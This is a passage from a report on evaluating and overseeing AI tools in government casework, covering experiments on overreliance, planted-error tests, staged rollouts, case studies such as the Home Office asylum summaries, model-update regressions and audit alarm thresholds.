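A remedy that makes staff reject more wrong outputs may also make them reject more right ones. One common proposal is to have people decide before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI's suggestions were right 75 per cent of the time. Depending on the design, participants decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

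When the AI was wrong about a meal, participants in these three designs accepted its choice of ingredient 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Accuracy across all meals was almost the same (57 against 56 per cent), which implies that participants in the three designs made less use of the right suggestions. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people who worked without it chose the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent in the three designs and 8 per cent with immediate advice.

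The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. The overall gain on wrong suggestions was clear only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking. A caseworker who decides first also has to do the whole task, which removes most of the time saving, so deciding first makes more sense for a few high-stakes decisions than for every routine question.

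Warnings and highlighting take less effort. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a trial in which 400 people answered two hard law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. A quarter saw plain advice, and another quarter saw advice with a reminder to verify it. Of the other two groups, one saw advice with the words the model was less sure of in red or pink, and the other saw an argument that left the final answer unstated. The table gives the results for the reasoning questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

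| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Did not switch to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

All three changes helped people resist wrong advice. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated also seem to have made some people less likely to follow right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder helped people both resist wrong advice and follow right advice, and only on one of the two tasks. For the jars, none of the changes improved the balance between the two. When the advice left out the final number, people were more likely to ignore bad estimates entirely (43 against 15 per cent) but followed good ones less often (67 against 91 per cent).

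The reminder's success is fragile. The researchers compared the balance between the two rates 12 times, using several definitions of following the advice for the jars, and found one significant improvement, which could easily be due to chance. They also point out that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they covered. In one study they reviewed, for example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

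More specific information about a tool's errors seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find errors and rely on it appropriately across three kinds of task. A department could write such descriptions from its own test results, for example "often wrong about irregular earnings" or "misses changes of address in scanned letters". Training could use the same material and give staff real mistakes to find. Williams points out that institutions like training because it is inexpensive and shows that they are doing something, but trainers often have no evidence about where a tool fails.

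The traditional check on important decisions is a second reader. If one reader catches 60 per cent of wrong outputs and a second catches 60 per cent of the rest, together they catch 84 per cent. But some errors are harder for everybody to catch. Suppose half of the wrong outputs are obvious and each reader catches 90 per cent of them, but only 30 per cent of the subtle half. One reader still catches 60 per cent of all wrong outputs, but two catch only 75 per cent. The second reader helps even less if she can see that a colleague has already approved the output. Two readers also wrongly reject more correct outputs than one would, unless someone settles their disagreements.

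### Finding time for the checks

Suppose an office produces 200 outputs a day and a proper check of each takes three minutes. Checking them all takes ten hours, more than one person's working day. If the chatbot saves four minutes per output, it saves 13 hours and 20 minutes in total, and checking uses three-quarters of that.

If one person has two hours to check 200 outputs, she has 36 seconds for each. She may be able to see that there is a link, but she can hardly open it, read the source and compare it with the claim. She would do better to check 40 outputs properly, provided the department has openly decided that nobody will check the other 160.

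Checking only the riskiest outputs can catch most of the errors that a full check would, in much less time. In the earlier example, the chatbot is wrong 8 per cent of the time, so on an average day 16 of its 200 outputs are wrong. A simple test flags the risky third of outputs, of which 20 per cent are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. If checks catch 60 per cent of errors, checking all 200 outputs takes ten hours and catches between nine and ten errors. Checking only the flagged third takes three hours and 20 minutes and catches eight. A confidence score could also pick out the risky outputs if the department has tested its cut-off.

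### Measuring detection with planted errors

The 60 per cent in these examples is an assumption. A department can measure its own rate by putting known mistakes among the outputs that staff check and counting how many they catch. The mistakes should be ones the tool has made before, attached to closed or invented cases, and a coordinator should remove each one before anyone acts on it. The department should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not when.

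Keeping the timing secret matters because people check more when they feel watched. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants who talked through their thinking with a researcher opened sources 64 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those in the online experiment. Planted errors should be rare for the same reason. Thirty of them spread over 20 working days would be less than 1 per cent of the office's 4,000 outputs.

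Suppose staff catch 18 of the 30. The detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could be between 42 and 75 per cent, by the method used earlier for test scores. If the chatbot produces 16 wrong outputs a day and staff check them all, between four and nine will get through. Even this wide range may be precise enough to support a decision. In the earlier cost example, when an error did 5,000 of harm, checking was better than unaided work if the detection rate exceeded about 32 per cent, and the whole range is above that.

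A manager can learn almost nothing about individual staff from the same 30 errors. If six people each receive five planted errors and one of them catches three, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 23 to 88 per cent. Ranking staff on such results would mostly reflect luck, and would give them a reason to reject anything doubtful.

An overall rate also depends on which errors the department plants. The 18 might break down as follows.

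| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Invented source | 10 of 10 |
| Real rule applied to the wrong claimant | 6 of 10 |
| Important fact left out | 2 of 10 |

If 50 per cent of the chatbot's real errors are omissions, 40 per cent are misapplied rules and 10 per cent are invented sources, staff would catch only about 44 per cent of them. These staff need a way to find what a summary has left out, not more reminders to check links. The department should also have experts review a sample of rejected outputs, in case staff are simply rejecting more outputs whether or not they contain errors.

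### Whether human oversight can work

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that such checks can do what governments rely on them to do. He surveyed 41 documents, mostly proposed or enacted laws, that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. They include the European Union's restriction on decisions "based solely on automated processing" and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition.

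Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms assume people can provide it, but most research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. The promise of oversight then does harm by making a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt. When the tool fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the front-line official who did not stop it. Green adds that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that those which mention research usually express reservations. He would have agencies prove that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool, rather than ban algorithms or let them decide alone.

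In the maze experiments, overreliance fell when checking became easier or more rewarding. This suggests that poor oversight results partly from how an agency designs the work, which the agency can change. When they had the records and a child's safety was at stake, screeners in Allegheny County also corrected for some scores that were too low. These findings offer only limited reassurance. Mazes are easy to verify, and the screeners still investigated most of the families whom the model had wrongly labelled high-risk. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* rejected fewer than a third of the wrong answers, even with links to accurate sources and no explanation to sway them.

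A claimant may want someone to hear her circumstances and use discretion, so catching errors is not the only reason to involve a person. Green accepts that government decisions should respond to individual people. But this is a reason to have an official who listens to the claimant. An official who sees only the tool's output and approves it in half a minute has not listened to her or checked the output.

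Green's objection seems strongest for risk scores, because an official can't verify a particular family's or defendant's score by looking something up. It is weaker for an answer with a page reference, as long as someone has the time and the duty to open the page. A department can test whether its staff catch errors by planting some in the outputs they review. If they catch 2 omissions in 10, the department should not count their review as a safeguard against omissions, even if the law defines it as one.

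## Introducing the tool in stages

Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they adopt a tool. A department can get some of that proof from closed cases, but it can't learn how staff behave with a real queue in front of them until they use the tool on real claims. It can limit the harm by starting small and widening use in steps:

- Tests on past cases show how often the tool is right.
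- Shadow running, in which the tool processes live cases while staff decide without seeing its output, shows whether it is right about this month's claims too.
- A sandbox trial, in which staff use the tool on closed cases in a separate system, shows what they do with its outputs.
- A limited live pilot with a comparison group shows whether decisions improve under ordinary pressure.
- Wider use reveals rare errors and slow changes in how staff work.

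A stage gate should separate each stage from the next, so that use may widen only if the tool has achieved the results agreed in advance. For a housing chatbot, the gates might look like this.

| Stage | Result needed to go on | Who decides | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | At least 465 of 500 answers right | Head of quality assurance | Return the chatbot to its developers |
| Shadow running | At least 180 of 200 live answers right | Head of quality assurance | Switch it off; no claimant is affected |
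| Sandbox trial | Staff decide more cases correctly with it than without it, and catch at least half of its wrong answers | Head of quality assurance, after hearing from staff | Change the display or the training and repeat the trial |
| Limited live pilot | Less time per claim, and a rise of more than 2 points in wrong decisions ruled out | Director of the service | Resume the old procedure and review the decisions made with the chatbot |
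| Wider use | The same results in each new group of offices | Director of the service | The same, one office at a time |

These thresholds are invented, and a department should set its own based on the harm a wrong decision would do. A score of 465 out of 500 means the true rate is very probably above 90 per cent. The person who decides whether the tool passes should not belong to the team that built it, because that team will want it to pass.

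Going back to the old procedure is harder than it looks, because the department needs a written version of it, staff who can still follow it, and a record of which decisions involved the tool.

### Shadow running

Tests on past cases can go out of date if the rules change or claimants start asking about something new. Shadow running tests the tool on current cases. Staff decide as usual, and the department compares their answers with the tool's. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* points out that a department can record what a tool would have recommended even when nobody sees the recommendation.

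Suppose the chatbot and the staff answer the same 2,000 live questions and agree on 1,760. Experts judge all 240 disagreements and find the chatbot right on 130, the staff right on 90 and neither right on 20. They also judge a random 100 of the matching answers and find two wrong. The chatbot's accuracy is then about 93 per cent and the staff's about 91 per cent.

The experts checked only 100 of the answers on which the chatbot and the staff agreed, so the chatbot's accuracy could be anywhere from 88 to 94 per cent. But the agreed answers do not affect the gap between the chatbot and the staff, because both are right or both are wrong on each one. The chatbot got 40 more of the 2,000 questions right than the staff did, and the experts had to judge only 340 answers to find that out.

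Shadow running cannot show what staff would do with the output. It also works less well for summaries, because staff seldom write their own for the department to compare with the tool's. The department also needs a rule for when the hidden output reveals a serious mistake by staff. If experts find that a caseworker has wrongly stopped a housing payment, they should correct the decision even though this disturbs the comparison.

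### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues tested their question-drafting tool with staff of Colorado's labour department. The tool suggests topics for the official who decides an unemployment claim (the adjudicator) to raise with the worker or the employer, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics or types her own instructions, and the tool drafts questions that she can edit, delete or add to.

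The researchers built the tool by training a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 46,000 examples based on questions that the department's most experienced adjudicators had written. Everything ran inside the department's secure system, so no claimant's records had to leave it.

Eight adjudicators drafted questions for 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. None of them had handled any of these claims before. Each adjudicator worked on ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, with the starting condition chosen at random. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without. In total, the eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts.

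Six quality assurance staff and senior managers then compared the drafts in pairs. They saw the claim but did not know who or what had written each draft, and they chose the one that would be better to send to a real person. The researchers also included drafts by the model alone and the questions the department had actually sent when it first handled the claim. The reviewers made 1,598 comparisons, and the most important ones follow.

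| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool and adjudicator without | 750 | No clear difference |
| Adjudicator with the tool and model alone | 202 | Reviewers strongly preferred the adjudicator's |
| Model alone and the original questions | 90 | 54% preferred the model's, 31% the original |
| Adjudicator without the tool and the original questions | 105 | 56% preferred the adjudicator's, 26% the original |

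The tool did not save time overall either. Adjudicators using it were 4 seconds faster on average, which could easily be chance. They sent slightly longer questionnaires (4.3 questions against 3.8). They had good reason to edit the drafts, since reviewers preferred the edited versions, but the editing used up the time the tool had saved.

All eight adjudicators still rated the tool somewhat or very useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved them time.

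If Colorado had only compared the drafts its eight adjudicators wrote using the tool with the original questions, the department would very probably have approved the tool. The new drafts would almost certainly have looked better than the originals, because even the drafts written without the tool did. With eight satisfied users as well, the department would have credited the tool with an improvement that the same people had made without it.

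Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for that improvement. First, the eight may have been better than the average adjudicator, since participation depended on interest, availability and managers. Second, they had no backlog, and the prototype showed them the details of a claim in one place. Third, they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (a Hawthorne effect). Each of these would inflate a before-and-after comparison, but the group without the tool guards against all three.

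The researchers are more hopeful about the tool than their main result supports. They say the model alone significantly outperformed the original questions, but with 90 comparisons, a difference that large would arise about one time in ten if reviewers had no preference. They also think the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and so would probably help during a surge of claims, when departments hire many beginners. But their reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's.

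Some evidence suggests that the tool helps weaker staff. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they might have missed. Reviewers rated these adjudicators' drafts below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but the gap closed when they used it. This is promising for consistency between officials, but the evidence comes from two people whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, not by experience. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would test the effect properly.

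Nobody sent the trial's questions to a worker or employer, so the trial couldn't show whether better questions lead to quicker decisions or fewer appeals. This is a reason to follow a sandbox with a live pilot. Magesh and colleagues recommend gradual introduction with continuous evaluation.

### The Los Angeles pilot

A live pilot can fail because staff do not use the tool, a problem that a sandbox hides. In Colorado, adjudicators had their tool in front of them every other week. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot in which 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County could choose whether to use a chatbot. The chatbot was part of software that they already used to find benefits for clients.

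About 65 per cent of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Even if all 61 caseworkers had access, the total would be about 560 prompts. Use declined as the pilot went on. It was higher at sites that took an active part in training and where colleagues and managers kept encouraging it. It was also higher at sites that deal with clients quickly instead of over many months.

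Nava PBC, the company that built the chatbot, reports several reasons why caseworkers used it less or stopped using it. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others felt they already knew the answer or preferred official websites. Some feared that the rules it gave were out of date and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. The chatbot also couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines.

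Falling use is not always bad. A caseworker may skip the chatbot on questions she can answer herself, which is sensible given the results on easy questions. But if she stops using it because she cannot tell whether the rules are current, the department has a problem to fix. A department can't distinguish these reasons from usage logs alone, so it should ask people why they stopped.

The pilot compared caseworkers who had the chatbot with others who did not, but it did not assign them at random. It found signs that the chatbot made the work less taxing, though too few people answered the final survey to be sure. The 40 per cent gain in accuracy that the report highlights comes from a separate randomised experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, not from client outcomes in the pilot. Nava's head of evaluation and its director of partnerships co-wrote the report with university researchers. Their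 involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and the report is open about the decline in use, but a department should have its own evaluation run by someone with no stake in the tool.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) held back GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from government web pages, even though users liked it. The chatbot is not designed to support officials' decisions, but GDS has published more about the stages of introducing it than most departments do about their own tools.

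In 2023 nearly 70 per cent of users found the prototype useful, according to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). But GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) concluded that the prototype's answers were not accurate enough for a government site. Some users also underestimated the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS then set six criteria for the answers, including whether they strictly followed the official pages the software had retrieved.

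GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two later pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. Accuracy, as judged by experts and automated tools, rose from 76 per cent at the earliest measurement to 90 per cent. GDS then decided to offer the chatbot to everyone with the app. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that it launched in May 2026.

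In the later survey of app users, 73 per cent found the chatbot useful, only slightly more than in 2023. A gate based on users' opinions could therefore barely have distinguished the version GDS held back from the one it released. The surveys covered different people, and the later one seems to have had only 45 responses, so the true figure could be between 59 and 84 per cent.

The remaining 10 per cent of answers still matter. GDS explains that an inaccurate answer often covers only some parts of a question. The person asking will find it hard to notice what is missing. GDS does not say how often people reach a wrong answer by reading the ordinary web pages, so these results do not show whether the chatbot leaves them better informed.

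### The asylum summaries

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, piloted two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches and summarises information about the countries claimants have fled. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff with and without each tool.

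The summarisation pilot ran for two eight-week periods in 2024. Sixty officials had the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, with 15 working without it in each. Officials with the tool reported spending 23 minutes (32 per cent) less per case reviewing transcripts. Managers' quality checks on a sample of decisions found no difference between the groups.

Technical specialists read every summary before staff saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants, but it meant that the quality checks covered only cases whose summaries the specialists had passed. The pilot therefore could not show whether officials would notice a bad summary, which the department most needed to know before it stopped the filtering. Interviewees said the summaries did not influence their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them.

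The survey evidence is also limited. Both ministers and critics have repeated the evaluation's finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but that is six people out of 26 responses.

The Home Office's evaluators recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy in its early stages, and evaluating again afterwards. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods. A stage gate would also have required arrangements for continuing evaluation to be ready before launch, but these were still "being set out" when the summarisation tool went live on 27 April 2026, according to another of Norris's answers.

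Errors seem to have been more common after the rollout. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed the first check. At a second stage, 30 of 56 failed. The figures come from a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, and the group acknowledges that it is unclear what counted as a failure.

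Even if only the 30 were truly unfit for use, that is 15 per cent of the sample, with a likely range of 11 to 20 per cent. If the sample was random, chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 9 per cent. A stricter standard, harder cases or a change in the tool could explain it.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* objects that the specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries. A sample of 203 summaries is plenty for estimating the error rate, whatever share of the total it is. But the objection is much stronger if the checks are meant to protect applicants, because 99.7 per cent of the summaries reached officials unchecked.

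Sources disagree about whether officials catch the errors. Norris says officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing critical of the tools, reply that nobody requires officials to check the AI's text against the original. Both may be true, since an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. Testing officials with planted errors would settle the question better than either statement.

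Open Rights Group also found that monthly asylum decisions had fallen by about 42 per cent since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025. As with Colorado's old questions, this before-and-after comparison does not establish the tool's effect. Staffing and the mix of claims may also have changed, so the fall does not show that the tool slowed officials down. The Home Office says it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

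### Reliance after months of use

The asylum pilot spread 334 cases over two groups of 60 and 45 officials, or about three cases per official in each period. That is too few for officials to form habits. After several months, an official may have learned which summaries to doubt, or may have stopped reading the transcripts closely.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with continued use. The paper separates four effects, which are easiest to see with invented results from the sixth month of a trial.

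| Staff | Tool in months 1–5 | Tool in month 6 | Decisions right in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had it | No | No | 80% |
| Just received it | No | Yes | 88% |
| Had it throughout | Yes | Yes | 83% |
| Just lost it | Yes | No | 76% |

The immediate effect is the gain for people using the tool for the first time, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here a loss of 5 points. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 3 points, which is what the department will get in the long run. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it, here a loss of 4 points, perhaps because the first group is out of practice.

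A one-session trial measures only the immediate effect, so in this example it would show a gain of 8 points when the lasting gain is 3. A trial can also understate the lasting gain if staff distrust the tool at first and later learn when it is right. The skilling effect matters to anyone who plans to stop using the tool. If the department in this example switched it off, its decisions would be worse than before it adopted the tool.

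The researchers propose what they call a stepped double wedge to measure all four. The department randomly assigns staff to have the tool throughout, never have it, receive it on different dates, or lose it on different dates. Each month, the department can then compare new users, experienced users, former users and people who have never had the tool.

Many trials instead switch the tool on or off at random for each case, as in Dane County. The researchers show that this design biases the results if people grow complacent, tire of alerts or slowly learn when to rely on the tool. Colorado's alternating weeks have the same weakness, since an adjudicator who learned good questions from the tool one week could have asked them without it the next.

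The double wedge needs more staff than a plain comparison of two groups to measure the global effect equally well. The researchers tested it only in simulations and assumed a fixed tool that makes a single recommendation. If a chatbot's supplier updates it during the trial, that assumption fails, so the department would have to keep the same version throughout or treat each update as a new start. A small department could run a simpler version by giving half of its offices the tool six months before the other half and comparing the two groups just after the second receives it.

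### What a small pilot misses

Like a test sample, a live pilot may include too few cases from a small group to reveal errors. If 20 of its 1,000 claims involve a rare kind of tenancy and the chatbot gets 10 per cent of such claims wrong, there is a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that it gets all 20 right. The department also learns from an error only if somebody notices it. If staff catch 60 per cent of errors, the chance that they see none rises to 29 per cent (0.94²⁰).

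The pilot would need 29 of these claims, or about 1,450 claims in all, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. It is cheaper to cover rare cases in the tests on old files, or to leave such claims out of the pilot. The Home Office acknowledged that its pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. A pilot of a few months can also miss events such as the annual change in benefit rates.

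It is also hard to prove benefits with a small pilot. Experts would have to decide about 1,900 cases again from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in the earlier cost example (5 per cent of decisions wrong without the chatbot, 3.2 per cent with it). Ruling out a rise in the error rate of more than 2 percentage points takes only about 430 cases from each group, if the tool really helps that much. The example gate for the live pilot therefore requires proof that the chatbot does no serious harm, and leaves proof of benefit to the sandbox trial, where every case can test how staff handle a right or wrong answer. If only a few offices take part, the department needs more cases, because claims from the same office tend to be similar.

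### Objections to gradual adoption

Critics say, with plenty of evidence, that pilots make a tool look better than it is because keen staff volunteer and the project team helps them. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer hand-picked the first users of its ChatGPT pilot and then added interested staff, and it warns in its report that their experiences do not predict those of all employees. In Los Angeles, the heaviest users worked where training and encouragement were strongest. But volunteers can also make a tool look worse than it is. If Colorado's adjudicators were unusually good, they had less to gain from the tool than beginners would. Agencies can correct both biases by choosing offices at random from all those that would eventually use the tool, and giving them only as much support as every office will get.

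Early success may also make people careless. If a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, a caseworker who can spot every mistake still has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 answers. She may conclude that checking is a waste of time, and her managers may conclude the same from a good pilot report. Passing several gates could make this worse, because staff may take it as an official guarantee. But a department that gave everyone the chatbot at once would face the same problem and have less chance to notice it. Departments should keep planting errors after each gate, so that they can see whether staff are catching fewer of them before widening use again.

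A pilot may also never end, because staff get used to the tool, the contract renews, and nobody decides whether to keep it. The department can prevent this by setting a date on which the tool switches off unless a named person signs a decision to continue. This only works if the evaluation is due well before that date. Otherwise that person will have to choose between disrupting the service and approving the tool without evidence, and will probably approve it.

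The hardest objection to answer is that delay keeps a good tool from people who need it. Suppose a department decides 10,000 claims a month. If checks catch 60 per cent of the chatbot's errors, full use of the chatbot prevents 180 wrong decisions a month, so a six-month pilot covering a tenth of claims would leave 972 wrong decisions that immediate full use would have prevented. If checks catch only 20 per cent, full use causes 140 extra wrong decisions a month. A pilot would then give 84 more people wrong decisions before the department stopped. Without a pilot, the department might not discover the problem for two years, about as long as MiDAS issued its automatic fraud findings, and 3,360 more people would get wrong decisions.

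On these figures, going straight to full use is better only if the department is at least 77 per cent sure that the chatbot helps. This threshold depends heavily on how soon the department would discover, without a pilot, that the chatbot doesn't help. If it would find out within six months, being 44 per cent sure would be enough. So the case for going slowly is weaker for a department that measures its errors well, and for a tool whose mistakes are found quickly and do little damage.

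Departments can also avoid much of the delay. Few can train every office at once, so some offices will have to wait anyway. If a department chooses the order at random, it can compare the offices using the tool with those still waiting, while introducing the tool as fast as it can train people.

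## Deciding whether to widen, pause or withdraw use

A pilot tests one version of a tool on a few months of claims, with staff who are new to it. All of these change, so a good result justifies wider use only for a time. A department should set an expiry date for every test result and list the events that would make it expire sooner, such as a change in the benefit rules or a new model from the supplier.

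A tool's accuracy can fall simply because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a chatbot gets 97 per cent of questions about employees right and 80 per cent of those about self-employed people. If a tenth of all questions concern the self-employed, it is right 95.3 per cent of the time. If layoffs push that share to three-tenths, it is right only 91.9 per cent of the time, even though the chatbot itself has not changed. Widening use can have the same effect, because a new office may serve more self-employed people than the pilot offices did. Williams points out that an unchanged tool can also start to give out-of-date answers when the law changes.

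### When a more accurate model leads to worse decisions

A more accurate model can still do harm if it makes mistakes where staff have learned to trust the old one. Suppose a caseworker asks the chatbot 100 questions a week. The old version gets 10 wrong, all about irregular earnings, and she has learned to work those out herself. The new version gets 6 wrong, but 4 of these are about joint tenancies, which the old version always got right. If she keeps accepting answers about joint tenancies, she will act on 4 wrong answers a week, up from none.

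Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead use a perfect method that earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time and made its mistakes on objects with particular visible features, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to doubt it. After 75 objects, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. Workers did better after the update if it introduced no new errors. If Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right, they did worse than workers who had no update.

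The payoffs help explain the result. For a worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong, the update was worth a fifth of a cent per object, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. One wrong acceptance cost 16 cents. Workers' results settled again some time after the update, so the more accurate version might have earned workers more than the old one in a longer game or with a smaller penalty.

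Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. In the caseworker's example it is 86 out of 90, or 96 per cent. They simulated an update to a model that predicts deaths in hospital by training the old version on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000. The new version predicted better overall but kept only 40 per cent of the old version's right answers. Developers can train a model to avoid new errors, often with little loss of accuracy at first. A department that buys its model cannot do this, but it can calculate the score from its own test cases.

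More recently, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) found similar losses in large language models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, they kept the instructions fixed and replaced only the model. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, and they compared these grades with people's. The table gives results for the simpler of two sets of instructions.

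| Update | Agreement with people (2019 test set) | Judgements that went from right to wrong (both test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 46.8% to 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 45.0% to 46.7% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0 per cent as a share of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini got right. Their accuracy figures make sense only if it is a share of all judgements, which would mean the update reversed nearly half of the older model's correct judgements. The 2.3 per cent in the last row may partly reflect variation that also occurs between identical runs.

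The same GPT update raised agreement from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent under the other instructions, which made the model answer a list of questions about each passage. A department therefore can't rely on another team's assessment of an update. It also can't assume that switching to an older model is safe. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 changed 21.8 per cent of judgements from right to wrong, so a department that needs to go back should return to the exact version it tested.

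A signal that showed which answers an update had broken would save work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for one in small open models that answered multiple-choice questions, solved maths problems and wrote code. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, but mainly when the researchers already knew that the old answer had been right. With that knowledge, confidence ranked a broken answer as riskier than an intact one 82–85 per cent of the time on their main multiple-choice test. Without it, the figure fell to 59–63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Other signals did better on code and harder maths, but none worked on every task.

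The dependable method is to run the old and new versions of the model on the same reference cases, list the new errors by topic and give staff the list before the switch, because they may not notice the change themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which users often kept their trust in a model after an update had made it worse.

### Habits and skills

Staff who get used to following a good tool can keep following it after it gets worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, the advice was right 80 per cent of the time in the first 20 positions and 20 per cent of the time in the last ten. These players chose a good move 70 per cent of the time in the ten positions before the drop, 21 per cent in the next five and 33 per cent in the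 last five. The moves they chose before seeing any advice did not get noticeably worse, so the decline came from how they used the advice.

A fall that sharp is unlikely in a benefits chatbot, and ten positions gave the players little time to adapt. But Liu's proposal to test people under a deliberate drop in quality would suit a department. The department could give staff a worse version of the tool on closed cases for an afternoon, and measure how many decisions they get right and how soon they recover. It should also test them with good advice, since staff who reject all advice would pass the first test.

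Staff may also lose the skill to do the work without AI. Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall. Reading images also differs from applying benefit rules, and there is little evidence about caseworkers' skills. A department could collect its own evidence by having each caseworker decide a few claims a month without the tool and tracking how often experts agree with the decisions.

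### A monthly audit with an alarm

Suppose a tool's error rate in testing was 4 per cent. Each month the department draws 200 outputs at random, and experts judge them without seeing what staff decided. The department raises an alarm if the experts find 15 or more errors.

At the baseline rate they would find 8 errors on average, but chance alone will sometimes produce many more. If *p* is the true error rate, the probability of finding exactly *k* errors is

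C(200, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outputs from 200. Adding up these probabilities from 15 errors upwards gives the chance of an alarm. The table compares the rule with a stricter and a looser one.

| Alarm at | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Catches a doubling to 8% in the first month | Catches it within two months |
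|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 errors | 6.0% | 52% | 82% | 97% |
| 15 errors | 1.5% | 17% | 64% | 87% |
| 17 errors | 0.3% | 4% | 43% | 68% |

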